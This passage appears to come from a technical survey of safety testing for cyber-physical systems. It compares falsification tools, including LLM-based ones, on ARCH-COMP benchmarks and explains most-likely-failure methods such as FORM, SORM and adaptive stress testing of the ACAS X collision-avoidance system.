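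The table covers four requirements for the car with the automatic transmission. Every tool used the same input format. Each entry gives the number of trials that found a failure and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations those trials took. Column A is "speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds", and B is "engine speed stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds". C is "after shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds". D is "if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds".

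| Tool and method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random testing | 0 | 10 (19) | 10 (48) | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO: surrogate model | 0 | 10 (22) | 10 (31) | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA: simulated annealing, partly hand-written cost | 0 | 10 (83) | 10 (119) | 9 (294) |
| ForeSee: CMA-ES with tree search over parts of the requirement | 8 (473) | 7 (52) | 10 (40) | 10 (252) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo: Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (14) | 10 (37) | 6 (782) |
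| CRLFal: reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (21) | 10 (23) | 10 (53) |
| GLLMPro: language model | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 9 (317) |

Random testing never broke the 120 speed limit in 15,000 runs, so failing inputs probably make up less than one part in 5,000 of the design space, and guiding the search matters. Guidance matters much less for the engine-speed limit, where random testing needed 19 runs to find a failure and several optimisers needed more.

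On requirement D, random testing beat two of the optimisers, probably because the margins are again in different units and the engine margin outweighs the speed margin. A search that lowers the score first finds inputs that keep the engine slow, which also keeps the car slow, so it never reaches 50. The failure needs moderate throttle, and ATheNA's hand-written cost function favours an average of about 45 per cent. ForeSee avoids comparing margins in different units, and it succeeded in all ten trials.

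These comparisons are not entirely fair. Ψ-TaLiRo had to split 1,500 simulations among all ten of the car's requirements. ATheNA's developers wrote their cost functions by reverse-engineering the models, which a tester with a real black box could not do. Ten trials is also a small sample. On the 120 limit, ForeSee succeeded five times in the previous year's competition and eight times in 2026. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

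The language-model results look the most striking. GLLMPro gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, the requirement, the names of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs, and asks it for new test points. In all ten trials, its first test point made the system exceed the speed limit. LLM-Falsifier, a similar tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, also shows the model how the outputs changed during each run and when the requirement came closest to being violated. It needed fewer simulations on average than the competing tools on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP requirements, and on six it typically found a violation on the first run.

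A language model starts with the knowledge that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster, while a numerical optimiser has no information about the system before its first run. This advantage disappears if a supplier hides the names of the inputs, and it seems to be smaller where common sense is less helpful. On the gear requirement, GLLMPro took more than three times as many runs as random testing. The transmission problem has also been public for over a decade, so it may have been in the models' training data.

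### Driving software and robots

The competition's models are small compared with a self-driving car. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a car manufacturer what they found hardest about testing one. The top two concerns were how to test end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model does everything from processing sensor data to driving, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers selected 17 relevant papers from 1,389 search results. Sixteen of these were about generating dangerous scenarios, and eight of those 16 used search or constraints.

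One of the eight, EpiTESTER, is a genetic algorithm that temporarily switches off a scene's less influential settings so that the search has fewer to vary. Another, CoCoMagic, evolves scenes together with small changes to them, looking for cases where a new version of the software behaves worse than the old one. The practitioners thought this could help check updates. Only one of the 17 papers dealt with completeness, so research has concentrated on finding failures, while engineers also want to know when they can stop looking.

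*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists robot tests systematically instead of searching for them with an optimiser. The study combined six simulated handling tasks, two robot controllers and eight kinds of fault, such as swapping two objects in the instruction or making one arm react late. Of the 96 combinations, 74 made sense, and the method covered all 74 in each of five repetitions. This improved coverage, but the share of tests that exposed the robot to a safety challenge was close to that of random choice among valid tests.

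In 82 runs the robot completed its task but violated a safety requirement, for example by letting go of an object before the other arm was ready to take it. A search guided only by task failure would have scored all 82 as passes and moved away from them.

### When the search finds nothing

One ARCH-COMP model is a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that a tool called FReaK made it fail in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simple model to the runs so far, calculates which states that model can reach, and tests the worst predicted run on the real simulator. Random testing and the other tools that tried the condenser that year found no failures. In 2026, when FReaK did not take part, no tool found a failure, even though the condenser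 can fail.

A search algorithm's statistical guarantee can be misleading. Part-X, a second algorithm from the Ψ-TaLiRo team, estimates what share of the design space fails. For one requirement on a line of five cars, it found no failures and gave an upper limit of zero for that share at 95 per cent confidence, although ForeSee and CRLFal each found failures of the same requirement in eight out of ten trials. For two other requirements, Part-X gave the same limit of zero even though it had found failures in all ten trials. Its limits come from surrogate models, which can miss a very small failure region.

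If testers draw N independent test points from p(x) and none fails, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N. This bound does not apply to an optimiser's runs, because the optimiser chooses each test point using the earlier results instead of drawing it independently from p(x). A search that finds no failure shows only that one algorithm, with one cost function, input format and budget, did not find one. That result is stronger evidence of safety if the same search reliably finds known failures, which testers can check by planting a fault. For example, holding the accelerator to the floor breaks the 120 speed limit, but ATheNA found no failure in ten trials of up to 1,500 iterations each, even though its hand-written cost rewarded a high throttle.

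## What the most-likely failure is and how it is computed

Most-likely failure analysis searches for the failing test point x with the highest likelihood p(x). A search that stops at the first failure may instead return a very unlikely one.

Structural engineers call the most likely failure point the design point. Decades before anyone tested a self-driving car, they worked out how to find it using geometry, starting with an especially simple kind of input.

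### The nearest failure

A *standard normal* variable follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a test point consists of n independent standard normal inputs, u₁ to uₙ, its density is

p(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−(u₁² + … + uₙ²)/2).

The sum of squares is the squared distance from the origin, where every input has its average value. The density depends only on this distance and decreases as it grows, so the most-likely failure is the failing point nearest the origin. If average conditions are safe, this point lies on the boundary of the failure region, because any point inside the region has another failing point closer to the origin.

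The most likely failure's distance from the origin, β, is the *Hasofer–Lind reliability index*, which Hasofer and Lind introduced in 1974. A larger β means conditions have to depart further from the average before the system fails.

Suppose that a braking car hits a pedestrian whenever

u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 7,

where u₁ is the pedestrian's walking speed and u₂ is the delay before the sensor reports them, both in standard deviations above average. (The example is invented.) The boundary is a straight line, and the shortest path to it from the origin runs in the direction (1, 2). Points in that direction have the form (t, 2t), and they reach the line when 5t = 7. The most-likely failure is therefore (1.4, 2.8), and β = √(1.4² + 2.8²) = 3.13.

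If walking speed averages 1.4 metres a second with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the delay averages 0.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most-likely failure has the pedestrian walking at 1.68 metres a second and a delay of 0.44 seconds. A long delay can also cause a collision when walking speed is average, at (0, 3.5), but the density there is 29 per cent of its value at the most-likely failure. For fast walking to cause a collision when the delay is average, the speed would have to be as high as at (7, 0), where the density is about three billionths of that value.

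### From a distance to a probability

The *first-order reliability method*, or FORM, turns β into an estimate of the failure probability. It replaces the boundary with the flat surface that touches it at the most-likely failure (in two dimensions, the tangent line) and counts everything beyond that surface as failure. Because the density is the same in every direction, one can rotate the axes until one of them points straight at the most-likely failure. The position of a random input along that axis is again a standard normal variable, and the system fails when it exceeds β:

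P(fail) ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the car, Φ(−3.13) is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one collision in roughly 1,150 approaches. The boundary is straight, so this answer is exact.

Before 1974, engineers computed a reliability index from a *performance function* g, which, like robustness, is positive when the system is safe and negative when it fails. They approximated g by a linear function around average conditions, then divided the mean of that approximation by its standard deviation to get the index. The result depended on how they wrote g. Take a beam whose strength R averages 60 with a standard deviation of 9, under a load S that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 6. The beam fails when R − S is negative, or equivalently when R/S − 1 is negative. The first formula gives an index of 3.7 and the second gives 2.0.

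The distance to the boundary has no such ambiguity, because both formulas are zero at the same points. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) describes this as Hasofer and Lind's advance. It also applies to black-box testing, where the choice of units in a robustness score can decide whether a search succeeds but does not change which failure is most likely.

### Which input drives the failure

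The engineer can also use the direction of the most-likely failure to see what to fix. Dividing (1.4, 2.8) by its length gives (0.447, 0.894), and the squares of these are 0.2 and 0.8. Sensor delay therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in u₁ + 2u₂, the quantity that decides whether the car crashes, and walking speed accounts for 20 per cent.

If a supplier halves the spread of the sensor delay, the failure condition becomes u₁ + u₂ ≥ 7. This raises β to 4.95 and lowers the failure probability from 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Halving the spread of walking speeds, if that were possible, would lower it only to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

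After enough repairs of this kind, a single most likely failure point is no longer useful. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) note in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* that a design with the lowest possible failure probability lies between several equally likely failures, and that there is at least one more of these failures than the design has inputs. Otherwise the engineer could make the design safer by moving it away from the nearest failure.

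### The Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler iteration

When the boundary curves, the nearest point usually has no simple formula. The standard way to find it is an iteration that Hasofer and Lind proposed and that Rackwitz and Fiessler extended in 1978 to inputs with other distributions. It needs the value of g at the current point u and its *gradient* ∇g, the list of rates at which g changes with each input. One step goes as follows:

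1. Compute g and ∇g at u.
2. Treat g as if it kept this slope everywhere, so that its zero line or surface is flat.
3. Move to the point on that flat surface nearest the origin.

In one formula,

u_new = [(∇g · u − g) / |∇g|²] ∇g,

where ∇g · u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The iteration ends when u stops moving.

For the straight boundary, g = 7 − u₁ − 2u₂, and the first step from the origin lands exactly on (1.4, 2.8). Now suppose that fast walking becomes more and more dangerous, so that the car fails when u₁ + 2u₂ + 0.2u₁² ≥ 7. The iteration then takes a few steps:

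| Step | Point | Distance from origin | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | (1.40, 2.80) | 3.13 | −0.39 |
| 2 | (1.79, 2.30) | 2.91 | −0.03 |
| 3 | (1.89, 2.20) | 2.90 | −0.002 |
| Limit | (1.92, 2.17) | 2.90 | 0 |

The first step overshoots into the failure region, and the later ones move along the boundary towards a faster pedestrian and a shorter delay.

In *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write code for this iteration on a problem with two correlated inputs. The iteration converged after six steps at β = 2.74, which gives a failure probability of 3.07 × 10⁻³. Ten million random samples gave 2.87 × 10⁻³, so the FORM estimate was seven per cent too high. The code evaluates g three times per step, or about 20 times in all, whereas random sampling would need some 35,000 evaluations to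 estimate the probability to within ten per cent.

The iteration can also settle on the wrong point. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use a test problem in which the system fails when u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. The most-likely failure is (4, 0). With the sign reversed so that negative means failure, the score is the smaller of two numbers:

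- 0.85 − 0.1u₁ as far as u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- 2.3 − u₂ as far as u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

Near the origin, raising u₁ hardly lowers the score, while raising u₂ past about 1.5 lowers it quickly. Starting from the origin, the iteration jumps to (8.5, 0) and then to the correct answer, (4, 0). Starting from (0, 1.9), it goes to (0, 2.3) and then to (0, 5), where it stays. The density at (0, 5) is 90 times lower than at (4, 0), and FORM estimates the failure probability there as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, when the true value is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Kinnear and DiazDelaO chose the problem because sampling methods that keep following whichever runs look closest to failure also go wrong on it. Restarting from several points is a precaution that takes little extra computation, but it doesn't guarantee finding the most likely failure.

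### Replacing the gradient

A black box returns at most the value of g, not its gradient ∇g. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to run the system again with one input changed slightly, divide the change in g by the change in the input, and repeat this for every input. The code that Sharma and colleagues tested works this way. With n inputs, each step takes n + 1 runs, so two inputs need 3 runs and two hundred need 201. If the simulator is itself random, the difference between two nearby runs may be mostly noise unless the tester can use the same random numbers in both runs.

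Another option is to fit a surrogate model to the runs so far and use its gradient. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, did this for the stability of an earth slope, using 200 standard normal inputs to describe how the slope's strength varies from place to place. A neural network is a smooth function that a computer can differentiate automatically, so the number of inputs matters much less when computing the gradient. The result is the surrogate's most-likely failure, so the tester still has to run the real system at that point to see whether it fails.

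Testers can also search without gradients, using a method such as simulated annealing or an evolutionary algorithm. Corso and colleagues describe an objective that uses robustness for passing runs and likelihood for failing ones. It is easy to adapt to standard normal space, where maximising the density is the same as minimising |u|, the distance from the origin. Unlike densities, these distances do not become too small for a computer to compare. The search can therefore minimise robustness for passing runs and |u| − M for failing ones, where M is a constant large enough to give every failing run a lower value than any passing run.

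Pass/fail results are harder to search because small changes to the inputs almost never change the result, so the estimated gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, reports that the search for the design point then breaks down completely. A tester who already has one failure can still find a more likely one by *bisection*. Suppose the car fails at (4, 4) and passes at the origin. The tester runs the midpoint, (2, 2), which passes, then (3, 3), which fails, and keeps halving the interval. After ten runs the boundary is known to within 0.006, at about (2.33, 2.33), which is 3.30 from the origin. The tester then tilts the line from the origin slightly and keeps the new direction if its crossing is closer. Bisection only finds the nearest crossing along each line if that line enters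 the failure region once.

### When the boundary curves

FORM is too low when the boundary bends around the origin and too high when it bends away. In the curved version of the car example, β = 2.90 gives 1.9 × 10⁻³, while the exact probability is 2.2 × 10⁻³, so the estimate is about 15 per cent too low. The *second-order reliability method*, or SORM, corrects for this with the curvature at the most-likely failure. Breitung's formula of 1984 multiplies Φ(−β) by

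1/√(1 + βκ)

for each direction along the boundary, where κ is the curvature in that direction, positive where the boundary bends away from the origin. Here κ is −0.084, the factor is 1.15, and the corrected estimate is within two per cent of the exact value. The price is a full set of second derivatives, which takes on the order of n² further runs if the tester has to estimate them from a black box.

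The boundary's curvature at one point is a poor basis for estimating the failure probability when the boundary changes shape nearby. Vořechovský tested a wavy boundary where the failure region extends towards the origin in narrow tongues. FORM replaces the failure region with a half-plane whose edge touches the tip of the nearest tongue, and gives a failure probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the correct value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

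Another of Vořechovský's examples goes wrong in the opposite direction. The system fails when

u₂ + u₁⁴/33 ≥ 3.

The most-likely failure is (0, 3), and the iteration finds it easily from the origin. The boundary has zero curvature there, so SORM's curvature correction has no effect, and both methods give 1.35 × 10⁻³. But at larger |u₁|, the boundary bends back towards the origin. At (±2.84, 1.02) it is 3.02 away, barely further than the most-likely failure. Integrating the density over the whole failure region gives about 4.6 × 10⁻³, more than three times the estimate.

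The most-likely failure is a worse guide to what to fix than to the probability of failure. It lies in the direction (0, 1), so the squared shares are 0 for u₁ and 1 for u₂, and an engineer would conclude that u₁ does not matter. Vořechovský proposes a measure that uses all the failures. For each failing point, it takes the direction to the nearest safe points and splits it into shares for each input as before. It then averages these shares over the failure region, with more weight where the density is higher. This gives u₁ a share of 0.57 and u₂ 0.43. The measure also works with pass/fail results, since it uses only the positions of the safe and failing points.

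Several separate failure regions cause a similar error, because FORM counts only the one that contains its point.

### A density is not a probability

The density at the car's most-likely failure is

p(1.4, 2.8) = exp(−4.9)/(2π) ≈ 0.0012.

This density must be multiplied by an area to give a probability. The chance of meeting exactly this walking speed and this delay is therefore zero, not about one in 800, because a single point has no area. For example, the chance that both inputs fall inside a square of side 0.1 around the point is about 0.0012 × 0.01, or 12 in a million.

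The density happens to be close to the failure probability of 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ here. With 100 inputs and the same β, the failure probability for a flat boundary is still 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, but the density at the most-likely failure is about 10⁻⁴². The density also depends on the units, and measuring the delay in milliseconds instead of seconds divides it by 1,000. A tester can use densities to rank failures within one fixed set of coordinates, but not to compare two systems with different inputs or to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

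Even within one set of coordinates, the failure with the highest density can contribute little to the total risk. Suppose that a system with one standard normal input fails between 3.00 and 3.01, because of a rounding error, and again everywhere above 3.2. The most-likely failure is at 3.00. But the interval from 3.00 to 3.01 has a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, while the region above 3.2 is about sixteen times more probable. Fixing the failures in that interval would remove about six per cent of the risk.

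### The answer depends on the coordinates

Rescaling an input can also change which failure has the highest density. For example, a system might have one input x with a standard lognormal distribution, so the natural logarithm of x is standard normal. The system fails if x is 0.3 or less, or 3 or more.

| | x ≤ 0.3 | x ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density of x | **0.644** | 0.073 |
| Highest density of log x | 0.193 | **0.218** |
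| Probability of the region | 0.114 | 0.136 |

An engineer who works with x finds that the density at x = 0.3 is nine times the density at x = 3, and concludes that 0.3 is the most likely failure. A colleague who records the same data on a logarithmic scale concludes that it is 3. They agree about the system, the data and the probability of each region. They disagree because converting a density from log x to x divides it by x. The ordinary scale squeezes small values together, which raises their density, and spreads large values out, which lowers theirs.

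This can happen with any quantity that has more than one natural scale. Two testers with the same correct model of the weather can report different most-likely failures if one describes a wet road by its friction and the other by the stopping distance, which is inversely proportional to friction. Falsification and failure probability estimation do not have this problem, and neither does finding the most likely failure in a finite list of disturbances, where p(x) is a true probability.

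Structural engineers avoid the ambiguity by agreeing on one scale. They convert each input to a standard normal variable with

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)),

where F(x) is the probability that the input is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ turns that probability back into a position on the standard bell curve. A value that exceeds 97.7 per cent of all others becomes u = 2, for example. The ranking of values is the same for x and log x, so both engineers arrive at the same u. In the lognormal example, u equals log x, and the most-likely failure is x = 3, with β = 1.10 against 1.20 for x = 0.3.

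This makes results reproducible, but it is still a convention. Vořechovský points out that the design point may not be the most likely failure under the original density. When engineers report "the most probable point", they mean the point that is most probable after this conversion, so a black-box tester who maximises p(x) directly may get a different answer for the same system.

When inputs depend on each other, there is more than one way to convert them. The *Rosenblatt transformation* converts the first input, then the second given the value of the first, and so on. It needs the full joint distribution, and the order of the inputs can affect the result. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) knew of no application of it beyond a single example from 1981, and considered the *Nataf transformation* more practical. The Nataf transformation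 needs only the distribution of each input and the correlations between them, and assumes that the inputs depend on each other as jointly normal variables do. However, many joint distributions can share the same correlations, so this assumption may be wrong for the rare combinations of inputs that cause failures.

Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli (2023), in *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions*, maximise the density in the original physical coordinates instead. They argue that inputs that depend on each other nonlinearly cannot be converted to standard normal space, but the Rosenblatt transformation can do this for any continuous distribution whose conditional distributions are known, though these may be hard to compute. Their method worked well in a test with seven inputs and 15 failure conditions, where randomly sampled failures clustered around the points it had found.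 But taking the logarithm of an input would change its answer, so a report of a most-likely failure should state the coordinates along with the point.

### Where typical failures lie

A most-likely failure on the boundary is also a bare failure. In the braking example, the car touches the pedestrian just as it comes to a stop, and a slightly shorter sensor delay would have prevented the contact. Broccardo and Royset describe the design point as the likeliest way to reach the boundary, not the expected state of a system that has failed. They propose adding a *Mean Failure Point*, which represents a failure of average severity. For a flat boundary, it lies in the same direction at a distance of

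φ(β)/Φ(−β),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For the car this is 3.40 instead of 3.13, which moves the point from (1.4, 2.8) to (1.52, 3.05).

The difference is small with two inputs, but with many, failing runs look nothing like the most-likely failure. Suppose the car takes 100 distance readings, each with an independent standard normal error, and crashes when the errors add up to 31.3 or more. The boundary is flat, and the nearest failing point has all 100 errors at 0.313, so β = 0.313 × √100 = 3.13. The failure probability is again 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. In this most-likely failure, every reading is off by the same small amount in the same direction, and the car crashes because these errors add up.

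In a real failing run, unlike in the most-likely failure, the errors scatter mostly between −2 and +2, as they do in any run. Only their average is unusual, at about 0.34 instead of zero. The squared distance of such a run from the origin has two parts. The part in the direction of failure averages 11.7. Each of the 99 directions at right angles to it adds 1 on average, because the errors vary there just as they do in a safe run. The total is 110.7, which gives a distance of about 10.5. The density at that distance is some 10²² times lower than at the most-likely failure, but nearly all failures occur there because there is so much more space.

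Katafygiotis and Zuev used this geometry to object to the design point in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (2008). Random points with n standard normal inputs concentrate in a thin shell about √n from the origin, which they call the *important ring*. With 100 inputs, about 95 per cent of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the origin, and the chance that one lies within 3.13 is around 10⁻³². As Vořechovský recounts, they used this to explain why sampling around the design point becomes impractical. Inputs near the design point almost never occur, and the boundary may have a different shape in the ring, where the system actually fails.

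A very slight curve is enough to make this matter. Suppose that a system fails when

u₁ ≥ 3.13 + 0.01(u₂² + … + uₙ²).

The most-likely failure has u₁ = 3.13 and all other inputs at zero for every n, so FORM always gives 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. With two inputs, this estimate is only three per cent too high. With 100 inputs, the sum of squares is close to 99 in almost every run, which moves the effective limit for u₁ to about 4.12. The true failure probability is then 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the FORM estimate is too high by a factor of about 40. If the plus sign becomes a minus, the most-likely failure is unchanged, but the true probability rises to 0.017 and the FORM estimate is too low by a factor of about 20.

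The most-likely failure shows the direction in which a system is weak, even when it is not a typical failure. In the example with 100 readings, averaging many failing runs cancels the scatter and leaves every error at 0.34, which is the most-likely failure scaled up by nine per cent. The most-likely failure therefore shows that the car cannot tolerate a small constant bias in its sensor, which would be hard to see in any single failing run. But finding no similar runs in the car's driving records would not be reassuring, because individual failing runs also contain scatter.

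Results from problems with many inputs partly support this defence. For the slope with 200 inputs, Robjanghvad and Youwai obtained consistent failure probabilities from FORM, random sampling and importance sampling, down to about 10⁻³. However, a simple linear model of the logarithm of the slope's safety factor predicted the failure probability as well as their neural network did, so the boundary was close to flat, which is the best case for FORM. Au and Beck, in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that even sampling around design points can work in many dimensions if the samples have nearly the same spread as the original inputs. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes more cautiously that FORM may work well in many engineering problems of this kind but gives no indication of its own accuracy.

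A tester can get some evidence of whether the boundary is flat by taking failing runs found by another method and measuring how far each one lies from the origin in the direction of the most-likely failure. If the boundary is flat, none of these distances is below β, and larger distances are rarer. In the example with 100 inputs and a slight curve, almost none would be near 3.13, and most would be above 4. In Vořechovský's example with u₁⁴, many would be close to 1 although β is 3, because those failures come mainly from u₁, whose importance is zero when computed from the most-likely failure.

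## Finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure

Structural engineers look for the most likely failure in a fixed list of inputs. In an encounter between two aircraft, however, the pilots can steer differently every second, and each choice changes what can still go wrong later. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues developed for such cases, builds the most likely failure one step at a time. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from repeated trials which actions bring the highest total reward.

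The program acts as an adversary to the system under test. At each step t it picks a disturbance x_t, and the simulator moves the scene forward by one step. The likelihood of the disturbance, p(x_t | s_t), can depend on the state s_t of the scene. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may be more likely to stop than one in the middle of the road. The run ends when the system fails or reaches a maximum number of steps. Given the state, the disturbance at each step is independent of the earlier ones, so the likelihood of a whole path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The goal is to

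maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all paths that end in failure.

### The reward

Lee and colleagues turn this goal into a reward with three parts:

- log p(x | s) for every step before the end
- a bonus R if the run ends in failure
- minus the miss distance d if the run ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, and every failure receives the same bonus, so a more likely failure always has a higher total. The miss distance affects only runs that don't end in failure, and guides the search until it finds a failure.

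The bonus has to be large enough. Take three invented paths at a pedestrian crossing, with the highest total reward in bold:

| Path | Likelihood | R = 0 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres | 10⁻² | **−7.6** | −7.6 | −7.6 |
| Pedestrian speeds up, collision | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | **−3.8** | **86.2** |
| Pedestrian turns back and sprints, collision | 10⁻⁹ | −20.7 | −10.7 | 79.3 |

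With no bonus, the search returns the safe crossing. It returns the more likely collision once R exceeds 6.2. In general, the reward recovers the most likely failing path if every passing path satisfies

R + d > log(likelihood of the passing path ÷ likelihood of the most likely failing path).

If a failure takes 50 disturbances that are each ten times less likely than a harmless alternative, the right-hand side is 115. Testers don't know this number in advance, but they can choose a large R because adding the same bonus to every failure doesn't change their ranking. A very large bonus can still make learning harder. The two collisions in the table differ by 6.9 in reward, and a program that estimates average rewards from noisy samples can easily miss that difference when the bonus is 10,000.

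Some of the published formulas contain slips that matter when implementing the method. Lee and colleagues end their derivation by replacing the sum of logarithms with the product of likelihoods, but leave the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. Under that formula, the example would need no bonus. The 2021 survey by Corso and colleagues rewrites the reward as a cost to minimise, but gives the cost of a step as log p when it should be −log p. Minimising log p favours the rarest disturbances, since log 0.001 is −6.9 and log 0.5 is −0.7. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) has the reverse slip, giving −log p as a reward, but the reward in its experiments has the right sign.

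### Paths of different lengths

A run ends when it fails, so failing paths differ in length and their likelihoods are products of different numbers of factors. These likelihoods can be compared directly if the adversary chooses from a finite list of disturbances. Each factor is then a probability, and the product is the probability that a real run starts with exactly these disturbances and therefore fails. Late failures may still be more common than early ones, because many slightly different paths can lead to them and each product covers only one path.

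Continuous disturbances have densities instead, which can be greater than 1. Suppose that a car crashes at step 20 on one path and at step 30 on another, and that the pedestrian's acceleration is average in the ten extra steps. If the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, its density at the average is about 4, and the extra steps multiply the likelihood of the longer path by about a million. If the same acceleration is measured in centimetres per second squared, the density is 0.04, and the extra steps divide the likelihood by about 10¹⁴. The choice of unit can therefore change which crash the search reports.

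Testers can avoid this by filling the steps after a crash with the most likely disturbances, so that every path has the same length and the same number of factors. If the highest density is the same in every state, this is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of that density from each step's reward, and an average disturbance then carries no penalty.

The size of the time step also affects the likelihood. Koren and Kochenderfer ran one scene with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds and then with 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. If the disturbances have the same spread in both versions, they cancel out more in the finer one, and a steady push that changes the pedestrian's speed by a given amount lowers the log-likelihood twice as much. A push that is 150 times less likely than average behaviour in the coarse version is about 22,000 times less likely in the fine one. Testers can't compare likelihoods from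 the two versions unless they adjust the spread.

### Searching when the state is hidden

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program that kept hidden information in memory between calls, so the adversary could neither read nor restore its state. Their solution relies on a *pseudorandom generator*, which calculates its numbers from a starting value called the *seed* and always produces the same numbers from the same seed.

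In this version, the adversary picks a seed at each step. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from p(x | s), then returns the disturbance's likelihood, whether the system has failed, and the miss distance. The adversary uses the list of seeds in place of the hidden state, and returns to an earlier state by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. This works with large simulators made of many separate modules, provided all their randomness comes from the seed.

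The search method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which playing programs use for games such as chess and Go. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each iteration has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, follow seeds that are already in the tree, or add a new random seed if the node has too few.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a list of seeds that is not in the tree, add it as a new node.
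3. **Rollout.** Continue with random seeds until the run ends.
4. **Update.** Add up the rewards and use them to update the average for each seed along the path.

When the algorithm reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is how often the algorithm has tried it, N is the number of visits to the node and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose that a node has had 20 visits. One seed has an average reward of −60 after 15 tries and another has −90 after five. With c = 100, as in the aircraft tests, the scores are −15.3 and −12.6, so the algorithm tries the less promising seed again. With c = 10 it would stay with the better one.

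The algorithm has so many possible seeds to choose from that it could try a new one at every visit to a node and never learn which are good. *Progressive widening* prevents this by adding a seed only when a node visited N times has fewer than kN^α seeds. With the aircraft settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has 4 seeds after 10 visits, 26 after 100 and 320 after 2,000.

The algorithm also stores the best complete path it has found, which usually comes from a rollout and would otherwise be lost. But Q is an average, so a seed that leads to one very likely failure and many poor runs can score poorly.

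Seeds also limit the adversary because neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances. The search therefore cannot make a disturbance slightly larger or smaller, and it finds extreme values only by chance. A normally distributed disturbance is more than four standard deviations above average only about once in 32,000 draws, so the search is better at finding failures that build up from several moderately unusual disturbances than those that need one extreme disturbance.

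### Failures in one system but not another

An engineer replacing an old system may want to know where the new one is worse. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The disturbances are the same until the systems behave differently, after which the same seed can produce different ones.

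The reward for the system under test is the same as before. For the baseline, the signs of the bonus and the miss distance are reversed, so the adversary loses R if the baseline fails and gains the baseline's miss distance if it passes. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs at every step.

The path with the highest reward is not necessarily the most likely path to a failure that the baseline avoids, although Lee and colleagues describe it that way. Among paths where only the system under test fails, the total reward also depends on the baseline's miss distance. If that distance is in feet, an extra 100 feet adds as much reward as making the two runs jointly e¹⁰⁰ times more likely. A tester can find the most likely path by leaving the baseline's miss distance out of the reward when only the system under test fails, so that likelihood alone determines how those paths rank.

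### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

ACAS X issues instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, every aircraft carried ACAS X. Two-aircraft encounters started from positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, while in three-aircraft encounters the aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, except for the vertical manoeuvres that ACAS X instructed. The pilots followed every instruction perfectly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by faulty measurements.

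| Failure sought | Encounters searched | Iterations per encounter | Encounters with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, older system does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Older system fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The 18 per cent in the first row is the share of encounters in which the search found a failure. It is not a failure probability, because the adversary chose how the pilots flew and the starting positions already favoured near-collisions. In random simulations of about six million encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000. For the other 82 encounters in the first row, nobody knows whether failure was impossible or the search missed one.

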